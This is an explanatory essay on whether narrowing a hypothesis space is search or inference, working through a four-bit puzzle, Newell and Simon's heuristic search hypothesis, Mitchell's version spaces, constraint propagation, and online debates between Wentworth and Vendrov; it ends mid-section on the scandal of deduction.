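# Does narrowing a hypothesis space count as search? Disputes over what intelligence, search and inference are

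## The question, with a four-clue puzzle

Search and inference are two standard names for how a person or a machine gets from a problem to an answer. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy use both words and agree on the clear cases. Trying every key on a ring until one turns in the lock is search, and working out from two statements that a third must be true is inference. They disagree about cases in between, where a reasoner finds relations that rule out most of the possible answers without looking at them one by one. Some writers call this efficient search, while others call it inference and hold that a good reasoner does it instead of searching.

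Part of this disagreement is about words, and part may be about how minds and programs work. A small puzzle helps to separate the two.

### The puzzle

There are four unknown bits, a, b, c and d, each of them either 0 or 1, and four clues:

- a and b differ.
- b and c are equal.
- c and d differ.
- a is 1.

An answer is a string of four bits, such as 0110, which means that a is 0, b is 1, c is 1 and d is 0. Each bit has two values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 such strings. The set of possible answers under consideration is the *hypothesis space*, and each complete answer in it, such as 0110, is a *candidate*. The statement "a is 0" is not a candidate, because it describes eight candidates at once.

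Each clue is a *constraint*, a relation that any acceptable answer must satisfy. *Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2007), a handbook chapter on programs that solve constraint problems, describes every such problem by its variables, the values each may take, and the relations among them. Its opening example is a university's exam timetable, where the variables are the times and rooms of the exams, and one constraint is that two exams with a student in common cannot take place at once.

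Here is what happens to the sixteen candidates as the clues come in.

| Clue added | Candidates still possible | Count |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0000 to 1111 | 16 |
| a and b differ | 0100, 0101, 0110, 0111, 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011 | 8 |
| b and c are equal | 0110, 0111, 1000, 1001 | 4 |
| c and d differ | 0110, 1001 | 2 |
| a is 1 | 1001 | 1 |

*Narrowing* means reducing the set of answers still possible, by any method. The table shows the size of the set at each stage, but not how to get from one row to the next. There are at least three ways to do that.

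### Testing, striking out, substituting

A solver can test the candidates in numerical order. The first, 0000, fails because a and b are equal, and the next three fail for the same reason. The seventh, 0110, satisfies every clue except the last. The tenth, 1001, satisfies them all. A solver who knows that the puzzle has exactly one answer can stop there. Otherwise, the solver has to test the other six to prove that 1001 is the only answer, which makes sixteen tests in all.

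Or the solver can write out all sixteen strings, take the clues one at a time, and strike out the strings that break each clue. This feels quite different from testing because it involves no guessing and gives the solver both the answer and proof that it is unique. It takes thirty checks: sixteen for the first clue, eight for the second, four for the third and two for the last. Someone who tests all sixteen candidates in turn, dropping each at the first clue it fails, makes the same thirty checks in a different order.

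Substitution starts from the last clue. Since a is 1 and b differs from it, b is 0. Since c equals b, c is 0. Since d differs from c, d is 1. The solver takes three steps and never writes down a wrong candidate. The answer needs no separate proof of uniqueness, because at each step the bit had only one possible value.

With four bits, substitution saves little work. A chain of forty bits, with one bit given and thirty-nine "equal" or "differ" clues, has 2^40 candidates, a little over a trillion. A program that tested a million candidates a second would need almost thirteen days to test them all, while substitution takes thirty-nine steps.

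### Which of these is search?

All three methods narrow the set of possibilities. Testing removes candidates one at a time (16, 15, 14 and so on), while substitution halves the number at each step. So a shrinking set of possibilities is no evidence of a search, unless "search" just means narrowing. To get further, one has to choose between the two definitions in use.

*Search in the narrow sense* is generating candidates and evaluating them, and the more candidates someone evaluates, the more they have searched. Testing involves ten evaluations, or sixteen with the proof. Striking out involves sixteen, even though it looks most like pure narrowing. Substitution involves none, or one if the solver checks 1001 against the clues at the end.

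*Search in the wide sense* is any general method that takes a problem and returns a solution. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) argues for a definition of this kind, in which the method must accept a fairly broad range of problems. Substitution qualifies, since it works on any chain of such clues with one bit given. A card with "1001" printed on it does not qualify, since it solves only this puzzle.

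So substitution is search in the wide sense but not in the narrow sense. Two people could agree about every step a solver took, including that she evaluated no wrong candidate, and still disagree about whether she had searched. They would be disagreeing only about what "search" means. How many candidates a reasoner evaluates is a separate question, which we can answer by counting.

### When substitution gets stuck

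The clue that a is 1 made the puzzle easy. Suppose we replace it with the weaker clue that at least one of a and d is 1. The answer is still 1001, but no clue now states the value of a single bit, so substitution has no value to start from.

Substitution is a special case of *propagation*, which means repeatedly drawing the direct consequences of constraints until nothing new follows. Rossi and colleagues illustrate it with two numbers, x and y, each of which may be 0, 1 or 2, and which must add up to 1. Propagation rules out 2 for both, because no value of the other number would make the sum right. It keeps 0 and 1, because each can be added to the other to make 1. Propagation then stops, with two answers still possible. In the weakened puzzle, it stops before it has removed anything, because every clue can still be satisfied with either value of any bit in it.

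A solver in this position can make a *case split*, which means supposing something not yet known to see what follows. Suppose a is 0. Then b is 1, c is 1 and d is 0, and the new clue fails. Because the supposition led to a contradiction, the solver withdraws it and tries the other one, that a is 1, which leads to 1001. This step is called *backtracking*. Rossi and colleagues count the branching and backtracking as search and the propagation as inference, and describe solvers that interleave the two. On the narrow definition, this solver has searched a little, because she wrote down one wrong candidate, 0110, where testing would have gone through nine.

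A sharper solver would not have needed the supposition. She notices that a differs from b, that b equals c, and that c differs from d. Since each bit has only two possible values, a and d must be equal. At least one of them is 1, so both are, and the other values follow by substitution. The amount of search depends on the relations a solver notices as well as on the puzzle.

It also depends on the *representation*, the form in which someone states a problem, which determines what its candidates and steps are. The whole puzzle can be written in terms of a alone, because b and c both equal 1 − a, and d equals a. The hypothesis space then has two candidates instead of sixteen, and it is easy to test both.

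### Hypotheses one could have, and hypotheses one has

The sentence "She considered sixteen possibilities" is ambiguous, and some of the quarrel about search comes from this ambiguity. The psychologist Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, draws a distinction that removes it. She writes about computer models that assign probabilities to a set of hypotheses and revise them as data arrive. The *latent hypothesis space* of such a model, or of a person, is the set of all hypotheses it could represent, and the *explicit hypothesis space* is the set it is considering now.

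Her analogy is an English typewriter with an endless supply of paper. It can produce *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian. The latent space contains every document that someone could type on it, and the explicit space contains the pages typed so far. People can read, edit or burn only the pages that exist, and a reasoner can likewise compare and test only explicit hypotheses. For Perfors, generating a hypothesis means moving it from the latent space to the explicit one. She adds that a latent space can exist without anyone listing its contents, as long as some procedure defines it. Here, the words "any string of four bits" define the sixteen candidates.

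All three ways of solving the puzzle have the same latent space, but they differ in which candidates become explicit and when. Testing makes candidates explicit one at a time, while striking out starts with all sixteen on the page. Substitution makes only the correct candidate explicit, at the end.

Perfors uses the word "search" for the move from the latent hypothesis space to the explicit one. She argues that during this move the reasoner works with the elements that define the hypotheses, such as the keys of the typewriter, and not with the hypotheses themselves. In the puzzle those elements are the bits, and substitution settles them one at a time. Someone who calls substitution a search may well be thinking of the latent space, which the solver narrowed from sixteen members to one, while someone who disagrees may be thinking of the explicit space, where the solver never had alternatives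 to choose between.

### What follows, and what someone concludes

*Inference* here means deriving new statements from those already accepted. People also use the word for implication, which involves no reasoner. The philosopher Gilbert Harman spent much of his career separating the two. Implication is a relation among statements, so the four clues imply that d is 1 whether or not anyone has read them. Inference, for Harman, is a change in what someone believes. Harman (2011) points out in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* that it takes time and uses up limited resources.

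Logic textbooks blur the distinction between implication and inference when they call modus ponens, the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", a rule of inference. On Harman's account it is a rule of implication, which by itself has no bearing on what anyone should believe. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984) gives two reasons for keeping implication and inference apart. First, a person who sees that her beliefs imply something absurd may do better to give up one of them. If the solver reaches 1001 and then finds 1000 printed in the answer key, she might reasonably decide that one of the clues is a misprint. The clues still imply 1001, but she is less confident in one of them. Second, the clues imply endlessly many statements, including "d is 1 or it is raining in Lima", and it would be foolish to clutter one's memory with them.

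Other philosophers have adopted this use of the word. Boghossian (2014), for example, uses "inference" to mean a process of reasoning that ends with someone adding some beliefs or giving some up. This is a little broader than deriving new statements, which covers only the adding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes two kinds of reply to Harman. Some critics think his picture of logic was too narrow, since some formal systems deal explicitly with changes of belief. Others accept his distinction and look for a principle that connects what follows from a person's beliefs with what that person ought to believe. Writers on computer solvers speak of inference in programs without asking whether a program believes anything, and for their purposes a stored constraint counts as "accepted".

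The four clues contain the answer in the sense that they imply it, but they imply it whichever method the solver uses, even if the solver checks all sixteen candidates. What the clues imply therefore cannot show how anyone got from them to the answer. Harman's distinction thus rules out the argument that there is nothing to search for because the clues already contain the answer.

### Two views and four tests

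Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether narrowing counts as search. Programmers call it "binary search" when they find an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the one they want, and repeating. A list of a million names takes about twenty looks, so nearly every name goes unexamined. But police who search a house look in the rooms, and a detective who concludes from muddy footprints that the man is in the cellar has made a search unnecessary.

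On one view, narrowing is a kind of search, and testing candidates is the crudest form of search. This view has roots in the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, who described problem solving as search through a space of possibilities. On the rival view, narrowing is inference, and it replaces search. The online essay *Reasoning is not search* takes this second view and describes a chess game won mostly by finding constraints on the next move.

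The two camps differ in more than vocabulary, because each view tends to come with further claims, which can be wrong about four things. The first is the behaviour of computer solvers, where we can measure how far propagation removes the need for case splits and how much computation that takes. The second is the behaviour of people, who may or may not run through many candidates when they solve a problem or form a concept. The third is where hypotheses come from, since the puzzle came with its sixteen candidates and its clues, and most problems do not. The fourth is the meaning of intelligence. Testing and substitution count equally if intelligence means reaching the answer by any route, but not if it means reaching the answer with little trial and error.

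## The view that narrowing is a kind of search

Newell and Simon made the best-known case for this view in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), first given as their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They used the term "symbol system" for anything, including a person or a computer, that stores symbols and has processes for turning them into new ones. Their *heuristic search hypothesis* is that such a system solves a problem by generating symbol structures, such as equations or chess positions, and modifying them until one is a solution. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, guide the process.

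They presented the hypothesis as an empirical law, like the germ theory of disease, and based it on two decades of experience with programs. An empirical law can turn out to be false, so we can ask what evidence would count against this one.

### A generator and a test

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. Newell and Simon answer that a problem consists of a test, which any solution must pass, and a generator, which produces possible solutions. A chess player can recognise checkmate but has no procedure that produces only winning moves, so she produces plausible moves and examines them. In the four-bit puzzle, the clues are the test, and counting from 0000 to 1111 is a generator.

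If the solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no solver could do better than chance. A solver can show intelligence only if the hypothesis space has a pattern that she can detect and use to decide which candidates to generate.

Their example is the equation AX + B = CX + D, for instance 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. A crude generator produces whole numbers in order, starting from 0, and the solver tries each one in the equation. With 0, the two sides are 3 and 15. On the fifth try, with 4, both sides are 23. If the answer had been 37/11, the solver would never have found it, because the generator produces only whole numbers.

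The school method takes three steps:

- Subtract 2X from both sides, which leaves 3X + 3 = 15.
- Subtract 3 from both sides, which leaves 3X = 12.
- Divide both sides by 3, which leaves X = 4.

Newell and Simon describe this as a generator too, because the solver makes each line by modifying the one before. She relies on the fact that doing the same thing to both sides of any such equation leaves its solution unchanged. She also compares each line with the form she wants, "X = some number", and removes the differences. Newell and Simon call this second technique *means-ends analysis*.

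The example is odd because it never branches. If a solver can continue from each line in B ways, she has B^D lines to deal with after D steps. With two continuations per line and twenty steps, that is more than a million. In the example B is 1, so she only ever has one line to deal with. Newell and Simon still count it as search, though they concede that it may seem "unusual, even pathological", since it involves a few trials and no errors.

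### Moving the test into the generator

Their reason is that a generator can do some of the checking that the test would otherwise do. The legal steps of algebra never produce an equation with a different solution, so the solver doesn't need to check for one. The same can happen gradually in the four-bit puzzle.

| How the solver generates strings | Strings she can produce |
|---|---|
| Chooses all four bits freely | 16 |
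| Chooses a, c and d, and makes b the opposite of a | 8 |
| Also makes c equal to b | 4 |
| Also makes d the opposite of c | 2 |
| Also starts with a as 1 | 1 |

The rows run from testing at the top to substitution at the bottom. At each step down, the solver moves one clue from the test into the generator, and it is hard to see why that should turn search into something else. Anyone who calls the top row search and the bottom row inference has to say which step turns one into the other.

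I think this is the best argument for the view, but the table shows only that testing and substitution lie on one scale, not that "search" is the right name for the whole scale. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time is still bald at the end, so a gradual change doesn't rule out a difference between the two ends. The narrow definition is also consistent with the table, since each row leaves the solver fewer strings to evaluate than the row above.

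### How much search, and how much intelligence

Newell and Simon hold that search is fundamental to problem solving, but that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence. In their view, a problem is hard because solving it without intelligence would take a lot of search. Someone who knows enough goes straight towards the goal, but without that knowledge they may have to wander.

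Newell and Simon use chess as evidence. Programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches before a move, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. They argue that grandmasters do so mainly by being very selective about which moves to consider, rather than by looking less far ahead. They equate intelligence with the ability to extract information about the structure of a problem space and use it to reach a solution as quickly and directly as possible, which means that a better solver usually searches less.

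They were also wrong to think that brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined around 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But the match supports their point about measurement, because two players of similar strength examined vastly different numbers of positions.

Under the heading "Intelligence Without Much Search", Newell and Simon describe several ways of searching less. A program that finds a weakness in a chess position could trace it back to the move that caused it and expect the same weakness in every position that follows from that move, instead of rediscovering it each time. A player can also search less by recognising patterns. They estimate that master-level play may require something like 50,000 patterns, each linked to suitable actions.

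They seem to use "search" in both senses, the wide one when stating their law and something closer to the narrow one when describing how an expert needs less search. They write of "substituting recognition for search", although recognising a good move is surely one way of generating it. They also contrast linear programming with problems where a solver cannot avoid search entirely, but soon afterwards write that in linear programming "the search does not branch". Linear programming is a method for finding the best value of a quantity under constraints that are all linear equations or inequalities.

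### The board with two corners missing

A checkerboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes will cover it if each covers two neighbouring squares. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares leaves 62. Can 31 dominoes cover them?

One way to find out is to try every arrangement, which Newell and Simon say would take "heavenly patience". The other is to look at the colours. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Neighbouring squares differ in colour, so each domino covers one of each. Covering the board with 31 dominoes would therefore need 31 squares of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

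A solver who sees this has ruled out every arrangement without looking at any of them, by changing the representation from the positions of dominoes to two totals. Without the idea of counting colours, the puzzle is hard for many people and for programs that reason only about individual squares.

This looks like a clear case of thinking in place of search, and Newell and Simon say they would give a system that found the argument high marks for intelligence. But they suggest that the solver may only have moved the search from a space of possible solutions to a space of possible representations.

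Whether that reply could be false depends on how search is defined. In the wide sense, anyone who finds the colouring by a general method has searched for it, whatever went on in her head. No observation could show otherwise, so on that definition we learn nothing from the reply about how she found it.

In the narrow sense of "search", the reply means that she generated several representations and evaluated them. That could be true of some solvers but not others. Someone who first counts rows, then studies the edges and finally thinks of the colours has searched through representations, but someone who remembers a similar puzzle and thinks of colours at once has not. Newell and Simon would presumably say that the second solver searched too, since they counted the algebra as search even though the generator produced nothing wrong. But using "search" that broadly makes the reply true by definition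 again.

Even when a solver does search for a representation, the search has not simply moved, because she can reuse what she finds. The colouring argument covers every board with an even number of squares on each side that has lost any two squares of one colour, whereas someone who tries arrangements has to start again with each board. The reply also leads to a regress. To search through representations, a solver needs some way of representing them. She may have searched for that too, but at some point she must have started with a way of stating problems that she did not search for.

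Newell and Simon did not pursue this reply, and they called the discovery of representations largely unexplored. The test reduces their hypothesis to a claim about process, that problem solvers reach solutions through a series of intermediate structures, each made by modifying an earlier one. This claim could be false, and observations of people and programs can count for or against it. It is also compatible with calling many of the steps inference.

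### Two boundaries that close in

In his 1982 paper *Generalization as Search*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell extended the view from solving problems to learning from examples. He treated the learner's possible generalisations as a hypothesis space and showed how a program could narrow the space without going through its members one by one.

Suppose someone wants to know which berries a bird eats. Berries are red or blue, small or large, and smooth or rough. A candidate is a rule that, for each attribute, either requires one value or accepts both, such as "red and smooth, of any size." There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such rules, and the rule that the bird eats nothing makes 28.

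The rule "red" is more general than "red and smooth" because it also covers red berries that aren't smooth. Mitchell's program uses this ordering by generality to keep track of two boundaries, the most specific and the most general rules that fit everything seen so far. All the rules that still fit lie on or between these boundaries, and Mitchell called the set of them a *version space*.

| Berry offered | Most specific rule | Most general rule | Rules still possible |
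|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | nothing | any berry | 28 |
| red, small, smooth: eaten | red, small, smooth | any berry | 8 |
| blue, small, smooth: refused | red, small, smooth | red | 4 |
| red, large, smooth: eaten | red, smooth | red | 2 |
| red, small, rough: refused | red, smooth | red, smooth | 1 |

When the bird eats a berry that the specific rule leaves out, the program loosens that rule just enough to include it. The third berry, for example, was large, so the specific rule can no longer require a small one. When the bird refuses a berry that the general rule includes, the program tightens that rule just enough to exclude it. In the last row the two boundaries meet, leaving only one rule.

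A boundary can contain more than one rule. If the second berry had been blue, large and smooth, the bird might have refused it for its colour or for its size. Both "red" and "small" would have been on the general boundary, and six rules would have remained possible.

The tightening step can involve some trial and error. After the bird refuses the blue berry, the program could require a red berry, a large one or a rough one. Only red fits the first berry, which was small and smooth, so a program that generated all three requirements would have to discard two. A better program first compares the refused berry with the specific rule, finds that they differ only in colour, and changes only that. The programmer has moved part of the test into the generator, as in the algebra.

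A much cruder method, which Mitchell (1997) calls List-Then-Eliminate in the textbook *Machine Learning*, gets the same result. It lists every rule and strikes out those that conflict with the examples, as with the strings in the four-bit puzzle. For the berries, the numbers in the right-hand column are the same, but the list has 28 rules, while the boundary method writes down five. With twenty attributes of two values each, the list would have about 3.5 billion entries, while the most specific rule would still fit on one line. But the general boundary can grow long, because the examples may leave many ways of tightening a rule.

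Mitchell had a good practical reason for calling the boundary method a kind of search, which was that it made different learning programs comparable. Some programs kept a single current rule and revised it, and had to go back over old examples when a revision failed. Others kept several rules at once. Mitchell could describe them all as strategies for moving through the same ordered space, and compare how much time and memory they used.

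The run in the table is also an inference. If the bird follows one of the 28 rules and the four observations are correct, then it must eat red, smooth berries of any size, much as 1001 follows from the four clues. Mitchell's method therefore gives no reason to prefer "search" or "inference" as its name. It does show that a program can keep exact track of a large hypothesis space while representing only a few of its members explicitly.

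### Search as general problem solving

John Wentworth, who writes online as johnswentworth, adopted his wide definition of search because he found that people arguing about it pictured it differently. Many imagined what he calls "babble and prune", producing complete solutions and discarding the bad ones. He thinks people seldom plan this way.

His example is planning a trip to the grocery store. The planner's calendar is nearly full, so she looks for a free hour first. There are plenty of stores, so she can choose one later. She then remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, which suggests going at the end of the day. Each consideration rules out many plans, and she has no complete plan until the end.

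johnswentworth adds that even textbook search algorithms do not generate complete candidates in this way. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, the algorithm A* works out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento and Portland. It also uses a heuristic to decide which of these subproblems deserve attention. A common source of heuristics is to drop some of the constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, and its length suggests which openings to try first.

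This is a good argument against a definition that counts only complete candidates, since it would be odd if A* were not a search algorithm. But it is weaker against a definition that also counts partial candidates, because A* may evaluate a great many partial routes. Under Ivan Vendrov's rival definition, a process is more search-like the more possibilities it evaluates, and he treats A* as a central example of search.

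For johnswentworth, the important property of a search process is that it is *retargetable*, meaning that someone can give it a different goal and it will return a plan for that goal instead. The usual objection is that this is far too broad, because a lookup table also takes in a problem and returns an answer, as does every other way of solving problems. Wentworth gives the same reply that ruled out the card with "1001" printed on it, which is that search means *general* problem solving.

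The reply rules out small tables, but not large ones. Any puzzle about four bits is determined by which of the sixteen possible strings its clues allow. There are 2^16 = 65,536 possible sets of allowed strings, so a table with one line for each set, giving an allowed string or "none", would answer every such puzzle. The table would solve a fairly broad range of problems, but looking up a line in it is not what people mean by search.

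One could answer that the table is useless for five bits, which would need a new table of about 4.3 billion lines, while a good solving method works for both. This seems right, but it adds a requirement to the definition, that the method be much more compact than a list of its answers. johnswentworth argues separately that evolution and training favour compact, general methods, but he doesn't make compactness part of the definition of "search".

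A reader of his post raised a related objection about a standard formula for fitting a line to data, which involves inverting a matrix. The formula considers no alternatives, but it works on any suitable data, so it seems to count as search on the wide definition. The reader would rather place the search one level up, where someone notices what kind of problem she has, recalls the formula, and judges whether it will work. He accepts that a practised solver may consider only one method. His proposal resembles the displaced search on the checkerboard and has the same weakness, because a solver who considers one method and succeeds has done little that could be called search.

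Another reader suspected that trial and error was hidden inside the constraints. For example, a computer has to go through a database to list the stores open at six o'clock. johnswentworth replied that trial and error is fine for small problems but scales very badly with the number of dimensions, and that most of the work lies in breaking a large problem into small ones. This claim does not depend on his definition and could be false. People who call narrowing "inference" would also gladly accept it.

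### Where shortcuts come from

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the view a different, historical kind of support when he argued in a 1960 paper that knowledge grows through *blind variation and selective retention*. A person, or a process such as evolution, produces variations with no advance information about which will succeed, and keeps those that do. Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles* quotes Campbell's boldest version of the claim, which covers all genuine increases in knowledge and every improvement in the fit between a system and its environment.

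Campbell argued that the shortcuts people know come from wisdom somebody gained earlier, and that anyone who goes beyond what is already known must search blindly. The online essay *The Principle of Blind Variation* applies this to practical problems. People usually have expectations about what will work, but those expectations come from the successes and failures they remember from earlier trial and error. On this account, the rules of algebra and the trick of counting colours came from many earlier searches.

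The main objection is to the word "blind", since scientists and artists seldom try things without any idea of what might work. Campbell meant only that the person producing a variation does not know in advance whether it will succeed, not that every variation is equally likely. This still allows a great deal of partial knowledge. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blames half a century of unresolved argument on both sides' failure to define either blindness or creativity.

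Simonton describes each idea by three quantities: how likely the person was to produce it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much she knew beforehand about its usefulness. *Creativity and Sightedness* (2015) replaces "blindness" with its opposite, *sightedness*, which comes in degrees. In the four-bit puzzle, a solver who uses substitution is certain to produce 1001 and knows it will pass the test, so she is about as sighted as anyone can be. A solver who starts from 0000 has no idea whether it will pass until she checks it. Simonton holds that creativity falls as sightedness rises, which fits Campbell's idea that new knowledge requires some blindness. Simonton's view also allows for plenty of routine thinking that is not blind at all.

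Some of Campbell's readers take "blind" much more broadly. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* discusses a reading on which a program that applies fixed heuristics still varies blindly, as long as the heuristics might be wrong. Its example is the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program that Newell and Simon worked on. If every fallible method is blind, Campbell's claim amounts to little more than the observation that nobody has an infallible way to gain new knowledge. A detective who reasons carefully from footprints could be wrong even if she never tried out several suspects.

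The claim has more content when "blind" has a narrower meaning. *Without Miracles* reproduces a comment that the claim is not true by definition, since we can imagine a world in which people gain knowledge by prayer. Simonton's talk *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021) separates Campbell's philosophical proposition from a psychological hypothesis, though Simonton thinks they support each other. The psychological hypothesis is more open to refutation because it concerns how people come up with ideas.

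Gabora (2013) uses Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* to make a different objection to blind variation and selective retention as an account of creative thought. Natural selection works on variants that exist together and face the same conditions. A painter who makes one sketch after another learns from each, and so judges the next by different standards. Gabora argues that the sketches are therefore not a set of rivals from which the painter selects. This objection leaves open whether trial and error produced the knowledge the painter started with.

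Even if Campbell was right that every shortcut came from earlier trial and error, people can use a shortcut without searching. The first people to chart a coast may have sailed into many dead ends. A sailor who follows their map a century later benefits from their search, but she isn't searching for the harbour. Similarly, a long history of trial and error behind the rules of algebra would explain why the rules work without making each use of them a search.

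## The view that narrowing is inference and replaces search

The online essay whose title denies that reasoning is search begins with a chess game. Its author, playing Black, was behind in material and short of time, with an exposed king, but had a rook and a bishop aimed at the pawn on g2, in front of White's king. White was about to block the rook by moving a bishop to g3, so the author had to act at once. Black's other rook, on d5, stood in the way of Black's own bishop, and moving that rook would open the bishop's line to White's queen and the g2 pawn behind it.

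Most squares for this rook would have let White's queen give check from h3, after which White's bishop could reach g3 after all. Only d7, d3 and h5 prevented that. A rook on d7 would still have let White check and then trade the queen for a rook and a bishop. The author chose h5, and White's queen then took the rook.

The attack ended a few moves later with a choice of the same kind. The author's remaining rook had to move up the file, uncovering a check from the bishop. White could answer most of these moves by blocking with a rook on f3, protected by the queen on h5. Only a move to g4 would put the author's rook between the queen and f3. White blocked on f3 anyway, and the author captured the rook and gave checkmate.

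The author was struck by how little looking ahead this took. Nearly all the effort went into finding constraints on the next move, which left few moves to consider. Constraints can also come from outside the board, such as from the clock, the tournament standings or the stuffiness of the room.

The author did weigh some candidates, such as the three squares for the rook, which counts as a small search on the narrow definition. This is consistent with the essay's claim that people do not reason by the kind of search that chess programs perform.

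One reader replied that chess programs leave most moves unexamined too. They use *alpha-beta pruning*, which means that once a program has found a good move, it drops any other move as soon as it finds one reply that makes that move worse than the good one. The reader argued that little search remains if the program looks at the best moves first. If every position offers 30 moves and the program looks four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, there are 30^4 = 810,000 final positions. Even with the best possible ordering, the program still has to evaluate 1,799 of them.

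The author had programmed alpha-beta pruning and knew that programs skip most moves. In the author's view, alpha-beta pruning can do this because of a fact about all games of this type, whereas people use structure specific to the problem in front of them, which may be new to them. For example, the line from h5 to f3 mattered in that position and perhaps in no other game the author played.

This explains why people might need far less search than programs, but it doesn't show that using peculiar structure is something other than search. Newell and Simon could say that the player had moved more of the test into the generator. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that good players rely on grasping what kind of position they face, and that the better someone is at abstraction, the less they have to search. Newell and Simon could accept this too. Mitchell's view supports the claim that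 something replaces search in good players, but recognising a kind of position is not obviously inference, since the player need not derive it from anything.

### Equivalent problems

People who write constraint solvers have a more exact reason to separate inference from search. Dechter's encyclopedia entry *Constraint Satisfaction* divides the methods into these two categories, as Rossi and colleagues do. A program that searches splits the problem into cases and backtracks. A program that uses inference replaces the problem with one that has the same solutions but makes more of the constraints explicit. Dechter's *Tractable Structures for Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2006) compares search to guessing, or to reasoning by assumption.

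Two problems are equivalent if they have the same solutions. If A and B are whole numbers from 1 to 4 and A must be less than B, then A cannot be 4, because B would have to be larger. Deleting 4 from the list of values for A therefore leaves an equivalent problem. Setting A to 2 does not, because it sets aside the solutions in which A is 1 or 3, and the solver may have to come back for them.

The textbook chapter *Reasoning with Constraints* uses this example to show how deletion avoids repeated work. A program that only backtracks repeats the check that rules out 4 for A with each set of values it tries for the other variables, while a program that deletes the 4 at the start does the check once.

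The algebra in Newell and Simon's example consists entirely of such steps. Newell and Simon credited them to a good generator, but under Dechter's division they are inference.

The division between search and inference is standard in teaching. Selman's *CS 4700* slides, which follow Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, contrast constraint solving with the searches covered earlier in the course. In those searches, a program treats each state as a black box and examines it only to check whether it has reached the goal. A constraint solver looks inside the state to exploit the structure of the problem. Selman adds that inference sometimes finds a solution without any search.

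Slides from UC Irvine show how close an ordinary problem can come to this. The task is to colour a map of Australia with three colours so that no two neighbours match. South Australia borders every other mainland region on the map. If the solver makes it red and the Northern Territory blue, Western Australia and Queensland must be green because they border both. New South Wales must then be blue and Victoria green. Tasmania, an island, can be any colour. The slides label the part after the first two choices "no search". Even those two choices could not have gone wrong, because the colours are interchangeable.

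Dechter's encyclopedia entry gives a general condition under which a solver never has to withdraw a choice. It uses a diagram with a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a constraint. If the lines form no loops, the solver can first make sure that every value of each variable has a compatible value at the other end of each line, and then choose values in a suitable order without reaching a dead end. In the four-clue puzzle, the lines run from a to b to c to d. The weaker clue, that at least one of a and d is 1, joins the two ends into a loop, and propagation got stuck there.

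Programmers distinguish narrowing from search. Norvig (2006), in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, presents constraint propagation and search as two separate ideas behind his program. Simonis (2005) asks which sudoku puzzles a program can solve without search. That question would make little sense if "search" meant any general method of solving problems, because a program with no such method could solve a sudoku only if it already contained the answer.

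### Counting candidates

Ivan Vendrov's definition of search fits this usage. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an online essay from 2022, he proposed that a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. A*, one of his central examples, may evaluate millions of candidates on a realistic problem. Vendrov thinks people solving a problem evaluate perhaps a few dozen, which he calls "not very search-like". A thermostat evaluates none, because it goes straight from a temperature to switching the heating on or off.

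His test case is Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations. The solver subtracts multiples of one equation from another until each equation contains a single unknown. For example, the solver might start with x + y = 10 and x + 3y = 16.

- Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 2y = 6.
- Dividing by 2 leaves y = 3.
- Subtracting this from the first equation leaves x = 7.

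The solver never tries a pair of numbers to see if it works. For a hundred equations with a hundred unknowns, the method takes roughly a million arithmetic operations. Even if each unknown could only be 0 or 1, there would be more than 10^30 candidates, and here the unknowns can be any numbers. Vendrov thinks it would be strange to call this a search algorithm.

Vendrov's definition is a matter of degree, so he does not have to say which step turns testing into substitution. He accepts that search gradually turns into its opposite as it becomes more efficient, since an infinitely efficient search would never consider a worse option.

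Vendrov and johnswentworth argued over the definition in the comments. Vendrov pointed out that the wide definition would also include Gauss-Jordan elimination. Neither disputed how the method works, and Vendrov offered to say "selection" instead, a term he took from the researcher Abram Demski.

Counting candidates is complicated, however, because narrowing can involve trial and error on a small scale. To find out that A cannot be 4, a program may compare 4 with each value of B. These trials take little computation because they test pairs of values rather than complete answers. Ten variables with four values each have 4^10 = 1,048,576 candidates. If nine constraints link the variables in a chain, each constraint involves only 16 pairs of values, so checking every pair once takes 144 comparisons.

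Later in the comments, Vendrov said he meant behaving as if one were going through solutions, not necessarily doing so literally. This looser reading gives up the main advantage of his definition, because behaviour alone may not distinguish someone who patiently tests solutions from someone who uses elimination. Both can return the same answer to every problem.

Lucky guesses are a further difficulty. Someone who tries 1001 first because it is her lucky number evaluates one candidate, as does someone who derives 1001 and then checks it. By Vendrov's count, they have searched equally little, but only the second knows that no other answer is possible.

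### What a reasoner has to suppose

Logicians have drawn a line based on what a conclusion requires, so it does not depend on a particular solver's luck in choosing what to try. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) arrived at it in *The enduring scandal of deduction* from an old puzzle about information. On a common account, the information in a statement is the set of possibilities it rules out. The four clues already rule out fifteen of the sixteen strings, so the conclusion that the answer is 1001 adds no information. On this account, no valid deduction adds information to its premises. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this a scandal, because people plainly learn things from proofs.

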